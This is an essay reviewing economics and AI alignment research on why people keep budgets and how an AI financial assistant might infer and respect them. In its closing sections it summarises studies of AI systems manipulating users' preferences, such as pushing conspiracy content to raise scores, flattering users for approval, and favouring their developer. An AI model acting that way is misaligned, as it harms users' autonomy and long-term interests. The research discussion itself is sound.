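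Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, they are among the shortest to write down. For any sensible explanation, there is one of similar length in which all the person's wants are reversed. They argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation is bound to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each of the person's biases.

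They illustrate the problem with a poker player who calls with a strong hand, which she could do for either of two reasons. She may want her opponent's money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

To choose between such explanations, an assistant needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them about each other all the time. One is that the plans a person makes when nothing is tempting her are a better guide to her interests than what she does when she is tempted. The planner's view of welfare depends on this assumption, which no bank record could confirm.

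Even knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to infer what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a naive person who buys a gym membership, intending to exercise, and then goes home instead. A sophisticated person with the same wants would foresee this and not buy the membership. A resolute person, who sticks to her first plan, would buy it and exercise.

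The first column of the table gives the values in their example, with k = 1. The second gives another set of values that would make a naive person behave in exactly the same way.

| | Wants to get fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Later benefit of exercise | +30 | +1 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it beforehand | +1 | +1 |
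| Value of exercising, as she sees it at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising without any discounting | +14 | −0.5 |

The first woman would be grateful for an assistant that got her to exercise. The second would be better off going home, because she enjoys having the membership and gets little from the exercise. The assistant can't tell from their choices which woman is which, even if it knows how each discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any setting, and that unlimited data would not remove it.

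Economists had met the same problem earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem through work by economists and computer scientists since 1993. Without further restrictions, many combinations of patience, wants and beliefs fit the same choices. Researchers can make progress when they already know one of the three. For example, if they assume that a tennis player wants to win the game, his choice of serve can reveal what he believes about his chances.

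The locked account in the Philippines is easier to interpret than a refused ticket because it paid no extra interest, so the lock was the most obvious thing it offered customers.

### Learning by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant could learn more by intervening than by watching. In the paper's setup, a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose half of the meals at a restaurant are good, but the user remembers half of the bad ones as good. She will behave like an unbiased person whose meals there are good 75 percent of the time. If her memory distorts every restaurant in the same way, the observer can't tell her from the unbiased person, however long it watches.

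The result is different for confirmation bias, in which people dismiss disappointing outcomes more readily when they are already confident. The observer can make one option fail several times in a row and see whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes biased users from unbiased ones, provided the user was confident enough to begin with. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes.

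The proofs don't cover present bias or budgets, and a bank couldn't realistically arrange a series of bad dinners to study its customers. But an assistant can intervene more gently by offering to change the budget.

### Who keeps budgets

Before it makes such an offer, the assistant needs some idea of how often people set limits deliberately. The most relevant study is *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing* (Koch and Nafziger, 2019), which tests whether different kinds of narrow bracketing have a common cause. If they were all the same mistake, people who made one would tend to make the others.

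In autumn 2013, Koch and Nafziger invited all first-year business and social science students at Aarhus University to take an online survey, which their 2016 working paper describes. About 21 percent responded, and 643 completed it. The students said how far they divided their monthly money into separate budgets, and whether they would set daily, weekly or longer goals when revising for an exam. They also rated themselves on 13 statements about self-control, such as "I am good at resisting temptations".

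Students made two choices designed to test for a clear bracketing error. One was between a certain gain of 24 kroner and a 25 percent chance of winning 100. The other was between a certain loss of 75 kroner and a 75 percent chance of losing 100. About 32 percent took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning 24 kroner and a 75 percent chance of losing 76. The opposite choices give the same chances of winning 25 or losing 75, so both outcomes are one krone better.

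The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Keeps separate budgets | Sets daily goals | Chose the worse pair of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control score | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Keeps separate budgets | – | 0.16 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Sets daily goals | 0.16 | – | −0.02 (not significant) |

Students who kept budgets were more likely to set daily goals, but not significantly more likely to make the lottery error. That error was more common among students who did badly on a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Budgeters did slightly worse on this test, but the relationship was no longer significant once Koch and Nafziger accounted for self-control and other characteristics.

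The published version concludes that the evidence consistently supports treating budgets and narrow goals as self-control strategies. The evidence that narrow bracketing comes from cognitive limits is less consistent. This makes it harder to dismiss budgets as another example of people failing to consider their choices together. But a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between students, so an assistant can infer very little from it about any one person's budget. It is also unclear why students with higher self-control scores budget more. Budgets may help them feel in control, or disciplined people may like keeping budgets.

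In another survey question, closer to the case of the refused ticket, a third of students were less willing to replace a lost concert ticket than to buy one after losing the same amount of cash. Students' answers were unrelated to whether they kept budgets. This suggests that an assistant shouldn't infer much from one odd decision about a ticket, although replacing a lost ticket isn't quite the same as exceeding an entertainment budget.

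Some people may also appear to have a budget when they don't. In *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (Lian, 2020), a shopper knows the price of food when she buys food but has only a vague idea of the price of petrol, and the reverse is true when she fills her car. If food prices rise, she doesn't properly adjust her spending on petrol, so she cuts back too much on food. Her spending resembles that of someone with a fixed food budget, though she never set one. An assistant should therefore be more confident that a limit is deliberate if the customer typed it in than if the assistant only inferred it from her spending.

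### An offer to remove the limit

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant has ruled out a lack of interest in theatre and starts with a probability of 0.7 that the woman's limit is an error and 0.3 that it is deliberate. It also estimates a probability of 0.8 that she would refuse the ticket in either case.

After she refuses, the assistant applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the probability of a refusal under that explanation. That gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for an error and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a deliberate limit. The probability of a deliberate limit is still 0.24 / 0.80, or 30 percent, so the assistant has learned nothing about which explanation is right, and ten such refusals wouldn't change that.

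On Sunday evening, when she has no plans to go out, the assistant explains that she could afford to spend more on entertainment and offers to remove the limit for free. She would decline with probability 0.2 if the limit is an error and 0.9 if it is deliberate. She declines. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for an error and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a deliberate limit. The probability that the limit is deliberate rises from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.14 + 0.27), or about 0.66. If she had accepted, it would have fallen to about 0.05.

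This calculation assumes that she considered the offer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a choice as a default tendency plus the difference in value between the options multiplied by how much attention the person pays. Choices alone generally can't separate these three factors, so a refusal may reflect a strong preference, a habit of saying no or a failure to read the message.

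The table shows what happens if some people would decline any offer, whatever their limit was for.

| Share who would decline any offer | Chance of declining if the limit is an error | Chance of declining if it is deliberate | Probability that it is deliberate, once she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Three quarters | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

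If half of people decline automatically, the refusal raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.40. An acceptance remains strong evidence, because only people who consider the offer accept it. It would be weaker evidence if some people pressed "yes" without reading.

Inertia of this size is plausible, since most of the savers in Dupas and Robinson's study kept whichever kind of box they were given. Distrust has the same effect. If the woman suspects that the company behind the assistant earns more when she spends more, she may decline the offer even though she sees no point in her limit.

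The assistant could check for both by seeing how she responds to offers with no obvious drawback, such as cancelling a subscription she has forgotten. If she ignores those too, the assistant can infer little from her refusal to remove the limit. The time she takes to respond may also help. Xing finds that response times in an experiment on visual judgments carried information about how different the options were, beyond what single choices carried. If she dismisses the offer within a second, she probably hasn't thought about her budget.

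Researchers are trying to estimate such habits and people's preferences together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, but it studies language models playing games. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives preliminary answers about when behaviour can reveal what a person tends to overlook. Neither method has yet been shown to explain why someone keeps a budget.

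The offer can also change the preference it is meant to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question, so their answers depend on its wording. The woman might agree to "remove a restriction" but decline to "give up a safeguard", though both would remove the same $50 limit.

### Better evidence than a refused ticket

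Choices about the account itself are more informative than choices about what to buy. A bracketing error doesn't easily explain why a woman would move her entertainment money to a separate bank, remove the card from her phone or ask for a delay on transfers. The assistant can also learn from how she responds to better information. In Lian's theory, people behave less as though they had budgets when they make their spending decisions together. If the woman sees all her spending on one screen and still keeps the limit, a lack of information is a less likely reason for it. The Australians who kept their savings and card debt after learning the cost are an example. But the assistant should keep the limit visible when it shows her spending, since Koch and Nafziger's students stopped following their daily goals when they saw only a weekly total.

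Paying for a restriction is stronger evidence of a deliberate limit, because inertia can't explain it. Suppose the woman has declined the free offer, so the probability of a deliberate limit is 0.66. The assistant then mentions an account that pays slightly less interest and makes her wait a day for withdrawals. If 30 percent of people with deliberate limits would choose this account, but only 5 percent of people making an error would, then her choosing it would raise the probability to about 0.92. If she turned it down, the probability would fall only to about 0.59, since most people with deliberate limits would turn it down too. They may worry about emergencies or already find their limit strong enough.

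The timing of her requests can help, but less than it might seem. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021), Heidhues and Strack studied people who must decide when to do a task before a deadline. Even if someone often leaves the task until the end, the delays can fit any degree of present bias, including none, when the observer doesn't know how the costs and benefits vary from day to day.

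Two people can finish a task early equally often even if only one of them has present bias. For example, two women each have two days to do a task, and each day it is equally likely to be short or long. The first woman has no present bias, and her task takes either one hour or three. She expects it to take two hours on average tomorrow, so she does it on the first day only if it takes one hour, which happens half the time. The second woman's task takes either one hour or five, and she has present bias with β = 0.5, which means she counts tomorrow's hours at half. Tomorrow's average of three hours feels like 1.5 to her, so she also does the task on the first day only if it takes one hour.

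An assistant can learn more from a request to loosen a budget when it can compare what a person wants in advance with what she wants on the spot. If the woman asks on Monday for another $50 to see a play on Saturday, she is probably changing her plan. If she asks only when she is outside the theatre, and restores the limit the next morning, she is probably tempted to break the plan. Even then, she may be responding to something she couldn't have foreseen, such as a friend calling that evening with a spare ticket.

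This also affects when the assistant should make its offer. A woman with a deliberate limit might decline with probability 0.9 on Sunday evening but only 0.4 outside the theatre. If someone making an error would decline with probability 0.2 at either time, a refusal outside the theatre would raise the probability of a deliberate limit only to 0.46. An acceptance there would lower it only to about 0.24, compared with 0.05 on Sunday evening.

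The assistant can check its inference against her later regret. If it pays for the play from other money, and a week later she moves the money back and tightens her limit, the limit was probably deliberate. Regret about missing a play is less informative, because people with deliberate limits also miss things they would have enjoyed, as Thaler's couple did with their wine. If she regrets going, the reason may just be that the play was bad. She may also understate her regret, because people can come to value an option more after choosing it, as in research Kanwal and Tran describe.

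The assistant also has to account for its own influence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. An assistant could make the same mistake if it persuaded the woman that her limit was pointless, watched her spend more, and took the spending as proof that she never needed it. Choices she makes without the assistant's prompting are better evidence of what she wants.

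## When an assistant should keep, question or replace a budget

An assistant often has to decide what to do about a budget without knowing why the person keeps it. It can still consider how much of a burden the budget is for her, what she would lose without it, and whether she could set it up again. The table compares the five devices on these points.

| | Spending budget | Savings kept beside card debt | Earmarked savings | Gambling stake | Daily work goal |
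|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What restrains the person | A running count for each category | A card with little credit left | A label, a separate place and sometimes a lock | Cash running out, with no bank card to hand | Not wanting to fall short today |
| Who sets it up | The person | The person, perhaps without meaning to | The person, often with help from a bank | The gambler | The worker |
| What it costs | Purchases she would have enjoyed | $540 a year in the example, about $12 for the median Icelandic co-holder | A little interest, and trouble in an emergency if there is a lock | An evening that ends early | Hours worked on the wrong days |
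| What pooling removes | The sign that the money has run out | The limit on new borrowing | The extra decision or delay before spending | The end of the evening's betting | The reason to finish today |
| How easily she can restore it | Easily, from the next payday | With difficulty, because she must save the money again | Easily, if she hasn't spent the money | Before the next visit, though any losses are gone | Easily, the next morning |
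| Evidence that it restrains people | Good that people keep count, weak that they spend less in total | Weak, and against it in Iceland | Fairly good for separate savings, less clear for locks | Good that people chase losses without a binding limit, though with small stakes | Mixed: 32 percent more work than with a weekly goal in one comparison, 10 percent in another |

All five can make a person stop and decide again before continuing. The woman with an empty account has to open another one, the labourer has to tear open a second envelope, and the roulette player has to go home for his card. Pooling the money removes that pause, even if the person has just as much in total.

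The devices differ most in what happens if the assistant makes a mistake. A woman who regrets merging her restaurant and clothing budgets may lose a few dollars, but she can separate them again on payday. If the assistant uses her $3,000 of savings to repay her card and she runs the debt up again, she may need years to rebuild the savings.

Most of these devices protect a person from her own later choices, but the Kenyan lockbox seems to have protected some savers from their relatives, and a fixed budget can stop a seller from profiting by raising his price. An assistant could therefore judge a customer's self-control correctly and still be wrong about whether she needs the device.

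The assistant can use these costs to estimate roughly how sure it should be before it acts. Repaying the $3,000 gains the woman $540 if she doesn't borrow again. It leaves her planner $1,320 worse off if she immediately runs the card back up for things worth 60 cents on the dollar. If those are the only two possibilities, repayment is worthwhile on average when the chance that she runs the card back up is below 540/(540 + 1,320), or 29 percent.

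Merging her two $50 accounts gains about 10 cents in interest and costs her planner about $5.70 if β = 0.5. If only interest is at stake, merging is worthwhile only when the chance that the accounts restrain her is below 2 percent. There is no such threshold for the gambler, because there is no financial gain to weigh against the risk of breaking his limit.

### Correct every violation of fungibility

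The simplest policy is to treat every separate account as a mistake and pool the money. It works best for someone who has had both savings and card debt for years and would reuse little of the credit freed by repaying the debt. She gains $540 a year without making any decisions.

The policy does worst with the roulette player, because it removes his reason to go home and gains him nothing.

### Leave every budget alone

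The opposite policy, leaving the budget alone, is best for people whose reasons the assistant can't see. Some married women in the Philippines may have used a locked account to keep control of money that their husbands would otherwise have spent. To an assistant, such a woman would look like any other customer who could earn more interest elsewhere. Leaving the account alone doesn't require the assistant to know anything about her marriage.

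Under this policy, a long-term co-holder who has no self-control problem keeps paying $540 a year, or $5,400 over ten years, for a restraint she doesn't need.

An assistant that leaves budgets alone also has to decide how to display them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever is displayed most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler point out that the director has to put the food in some order. Likewise, the assistant has to show some figure first when the woman opens it on the 12th, so this policy requires it to show the accounts as she divided them.

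### Ask the person in a calm moment

Asking works best for the woman who refuses the theatre ticket. A question on Sunday evening takes almost no effort to answer, and her answer may settle what the assistant can't work out from her purchases.

Asking works worst for a naive person. Suppose a naive woman has β = 0.5 and the assistant offers to merge her two $50 accounts. She expects to divide the money equally anyway, so on Sunday she would accept for 10 cents of interest. She would then spend $66.7 in the first half of the month. Her planner would be $5.70 worse off, even though the assistant asked her sincerely and followed her answer. The assistant could help by showing her what she spent before she had separate accounts, so that she doesn't have to rely on her own forecast.

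Even in a calm moment, people's current hunger can affect the food they choose for later. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who offered workers free snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Someone who sets her food budget after a large dinner may therefore set it too low.

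Kanwal and Tran write that a shortage of money has similar effects, making people give more weight to immediate needs. They also describe experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, though the odds were identical. An assistant could guard against these effects by asking about an important budget twice, a few weeks apart and in different words, and leaving the budget alone if the answers conflict.

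### Replace the device with a cheaper one

The last policy is to keep the restraint but make it less expensive. It suits a woman who uses card debt to limit her spending. An offset account would end her interest costs without giving her more to spend. If her bank doesn't offer one, she could repay part of the debt and have her credit limit cut by the same amount.

Another version pools the money in one account but still shows separate balances. Suppose a woman keeps $1,000 each for rent, car repairs, holidays, gifts and emergencies in five savings accounts that pay 0.4 percent. The assistant moves all $5,000 into one account that pays 5 percent, so she earns $250 a year instead of $20. If the car needs a $1,200 repair, the assistant can pay the bill at once, show that $200 came from the holiday money, and replace it on payday. It shouldn't do the same for a restaurant bill, because the five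 balances would then stop restraining her spending.

If the labels on the old accounts restrained her, this should work as well, because the labels are still there. But if the nuisance of logging in to another bank restrained her, the assistant needs to add a delay to replace it.

The policy is worst for people who need to be unable to reach their money. A Kenyan saver with a lockbox could honestly tell her relatives that she couldn't open it, but she couldn't say the same of five balances on a phone.

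The assistant should also tell the woman that all her money is in one account. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman and Welch, who argued in 2010 that rational persuasion leaves a person in control of her decisions, while deception risks bypassing her will. Telling her probably wouldn't make her budgets much less helpful. The Kenyan savers with safe boxes knew that they held the key, and the boxes still helped them.

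A sensible assistant would combine these policies. It could leave alone the budgets that cost the person little to keep, ask about the costly ones well before the person wants to spend the money, and offer a replacement when it has some idea of what restraint the budget provides. It would pool money without asking only where the person had already told it to.

### The case for the planner

In these examples, only the planner loses. The doer who wants dinner on the 12th gains from pooling, so we need a reason to say that the assistant has harmed the woman.

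Shefrin and Thaler recognised this problem in their 1978 draft. They imagine a man who at 3 pm prefers fish for dinner but will prefer meat by dinner time. Buying fish at 3 pm makes sense only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one, and the example gives no reason to think it is. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. He would order the right amount if he phoned in his order at 3 pm, and committing himself this way is sensible because he recognises his own bias.

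Under their argument, then, a plan takes priority because it corrects an error the person herself acknowledges, not just because it came first. By that standard, a woman who says she always overspends in the first half of the month has a better case for keeping her two accounts than one who set them up years ago and can't remember why.

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a harder case in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984). Some women ask their obstetricians to withhold anaesthesia during childbirth. The doctor may suggest leaving a mask within reach so the patient can breathe gas if she needs it. Some women refuse even that, because they know they would use it.

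An assistant that can pay from any account makes a limit harder to keep, even if it never suggests spending more. The anaesthetic mask in Schelling's example has the same effect on a woman who planned to give birth without it. Schelling took requests to keep the mask away seriously, as attempts at self-command. But an earlier wish can't always take priority, since a woman in labour knows things about the pain that she could only guess at beforehand.

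### Regret over too much restraint

Planners can also be too strict. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found that students who had just finished their winter break tended to regret not studying, working or saving more. When they thought about the previous year's break, they were more likely to regret not having more fun, travelling and spending more. Alumni looking back 40 years regretted their restraint even more strongly. Kivetz and Keinan argue that this happens because guilt about indulgence fades quickly, while the sense of having missed out grows.

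A woman wants to spend less on payday than she does at a restaurant, but at 65 she may agree with what she wanted at the restaurant. This is a problem for anyone who treats her payday preference as final.

Some people seem to know that they spend too little on pleasure. In *Self-Control for the Righteous* (2002), Kivetz and Simonson found that people sometimes chose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value because they expected to spend the cash on something sensible. A holiday fund can work the same way, by setting aside money for pleasure that its owner would otherwise put towards the mortgage. An assistant that respected budgets only when they reduced spending would wrongly keep suggesting that the owner use the fund to pay off debt.

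Regret reported decades later also has weaknesses as evidence. A person looking back 40 years does not feel the credit-card bill that a trip would have left her with, and alumni who come to a reunion may be better off than those who stay away. Because the regrets were about holidays and travel, they are a good reason to protect a holiday fund but a weaker guide to whether to eat out a third time this week.

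### Whether there is a rational self to protect

Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection. When people's choices conflict, economists often treat some as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

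They test the idea with an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in the cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on his reasoning or willpower. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there is no formula for weighing health against pleasure, so his reasoning may not settle the choice. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference for an assistant to discover.

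The same could be true of the woman's dinner. With perfect reasoning, she would know what the dinner would cost and what she would have to give up later in the month, but she might still not know whether an evening with a friend is worth it.

This criticism applies to the planner-doer model if we think of the planner as pure reason. Shefrin (2025) matches the planner with Kahneman's slow, deliberate thinking and the doer with his fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues argue that slow thinking evolved later and seems mainly to support fast thinking when fast thinking runs into difficulty. We therefore can't assume that slow thinking has a complete and consistent set of preferences.

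Thoma (2020) calls the argument a powerful critique when discussing a book in which Sugden developed it further. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence for them, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying those preferences. Replying the same year, Infante and colleagues accept that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence of purification, based on structural rationality. This concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, so the defence doesn't need an inner agent who reasons perfectly.

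The disagreement about budgets is narrower than it looks. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Paying for a forgotten subscription is a similar mistake. They also accept that a two-part model may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit. They are more sceptical when economists use it to explain ordinary behaviour, for instance by assuming that a typical student in an experiment has deliberately limited her own access to cash.

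That scepticism is reasonable when the restriction is only a guess. But the roulette player did leave his card at home, so we know what he wanted that afternoon without imagining a perfectly rational version of him. The criticism still has some force, because what he wants at the table is just as real, and leaving the card behind doesn't prove that his earlier wish should take priority.

### What choices alone can settle

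In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid the question of what people truly want by judging welfare directly from their choices. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she chooses differently in different circumstances, they accept that her choices don't rank the two.

We can apply this standard to the woman with $100 and β = 0.5. Before the month begins, she wants to spend $50 in the first half, but once it has begun, she wants to spend $66.7. At both times she prefers $50 to any smaller amount and $66.7 to any larger one. Between those two figures, her choices conflict, because she prefers smaller amounts before the month begins and larger ones once it has begun.

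The same method shows when either option is clearly better. She would choose pooling at both times if it added at least 6.1 percent to her money, and the two accounts at both times if keeping them added about 5.8 percent. For the 10 cents of interest at stake, the standard doesn't determine which option is better.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal. Some people might trust the earlier choice because the person makes it away from temptation, while others might trust the later one because she can only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't resolve the dispute.

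They do allow an analyst to exclude some choices from the comparison, such as those made while someone was confusing or manipulating the person. They also say that refining their standard this way can justify giving priority to long-run plans in the beta-delta model. Infante and colleagues object that excluding choices is another form of purification.

An assistant can still use the standard to check its own decisions. If it expects the woman to approve of a transfer both on payday and on the 12th, it can go ahead. If it expects her to approve on only one of those days, its claim to be acting in her interests depends on a judgement about which of her choices should count, and it should tell her so.

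### Thaler's warning about repairs

Thaler ended his 1999 review by listing ways in which mental accounting goes wrong, such as quitting work early on a good day. But he argued that we can't call the system flawed without knowing how to fix it. Because working out the best use of every dollar is too much work for people, repairing one fault may create another. He asked, for example, whether people taught to ignore money they had already spent would also stop trying to avoid waste.

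His wine example shows the difficulty. The couple could replace their $20 ceiling with a yearly budget of $732, enough for six $30 bottles and a $12 bottle in each of the other 46 weeks. The six good bottles would give them $60 worth of enjoyment beyond their price. But if their usual bottle crept up to $18, a year's wine would cost $1,008. The new budget would not stop them until it ran out in September, whereas the old ceiling applied to every purchase.

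An AI assistant could notice the change by February and tell them. In this respect, capable AI weakens Thaler's premise. It can track prices, compare uses of money and recalculate a plan with little effort, so people no longer need crude rules just to avoid the arithmetic. In practice, assistants still use shortcuts, such as the round numbers GPT-5.2 recommended in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations.

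But arithmetic was only one of the difficulties. The assistant also has to find out what the couple want, and faster computation doesn't help if their behaviour fits several explanations. SuperReasoner's problem is harder, because in his case there may be no answer to find. A plan is also useful only if the couple follow it. An assistant can remember and calculate for them, but it can make up for a lack of willpower only if they let it refuse them something.

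Easier calculation could even make some budgets more valuable. If sellers use AI to set a separate price for each customer, people will have a greater need for the defence against high prices that Burgh and colleagues describe.

AI helps more with the second part of Thaler's remark, knowing how to fix the system. An assistant can try one repair for one household and measure total spending, savings and debt over several months. It could keep the $20 ceiling for most of the year, try the yearly budget for three months, and return to the ceiling if the household started routinely buying more expensive bottles. Thaler had no practical way to run such a test for every couple.

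### What writers on AI assistants propose

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of the same conflict between earlier and later wishes. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily by refusing all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The researchers think it is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

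They show that two obvious answers can go badly wrong. One is for an assistant to maximise how satisfied a person is at each moment, by her standards at that moment. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who dislikes them. The first exposure scores −100 but changes his views, and each later exposure scores +100. From the third exposure on, the AI's total score is higher than if it had left Bob alone. A financial assistant that scored itself by its customer's monthly satisfaction could have the same incentive to talk her out of her budget. She might be annoyed once and then pleased every month, because she no longer wanted the limit.

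The assistant could instead follow her original wishes forever, but Carroll and colleagues show that it would still have an incentive to influence her. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his wishes, it would score best by always showing him more of them, which would keep him from losing interest. Similarly, an assistant that learned a woman's wishes when she set a $50 entertainment budget as a student might try to keep her living by it at age 40.

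Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose wishes count, and find problems with all of them. Some encourage the AI to influence people in ways they wouldn't want. Others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations, which here would mean leaving every budget alone. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people help friends through changes of mind without a theory of how to do it.

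Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, ask whether an assistant should satisfy a person's immediate preferences or challenge those preferences for her long-term benefit. They suggest that it could sometimes deliberately make its help harder to get, so that people don't lose the ability to manage without it. For the woman with two accounts, that might mean asking her to estimate what she has left before showing her the figure. They also say that an assistant may use evidence and argument to help someone change her behaviour, if she wants that help.

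They warn that an assistant may learn to please people at the expense of their long-term well-being, because its developers trained it on users' approval. The woman will probably rate an assistant that pays for dinner higher than one that reminds her of her limit. People also take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a friendly assistant could weaken her budget more easily than a bank's website.

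Sunstein (2024), in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI*, is more optimistic about correcting people's biases. He suggests that AI tools that recommend products to suit each person could allow for present bias by pointing out costs the person might otherwise neglect, such as the fuel a cheap car will use. He also warns that whoever runs such a tool may use it to exploit people. To help with budgets, the tool would need to identify which costs a person neglects. It could easily show the interest on her card debt but omit the extra spending that would follow if she repaid it.

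An assistant's advice to merge or keep a budget deserves less trust when the company behind the assistant profits from that advice. A company that earns a fee on each purchase gains when the assistant removes a spending limit, while a bank that pays little interest on deposits gains when idle savings stay where they are. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant can be misaligned if it unduly favours its developer over its user.

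None of these proposals settles which of Alice's two requests an assistant should follow, but it could make the conflict less likely by asking her more questions when she makes the first one. It could ask whether she wants to be able to cancel the rule, how long she would have to wait, what should count as an exception, and when the rule should expire. If she chose a one-day delay and a review after three months, she could cancel the rule today and have fast food tomorrow, and what she wanted in January wouldn't bind her indefinitely. The woman with two accounts could make the same choices on payday, before her friend suggests dinner.
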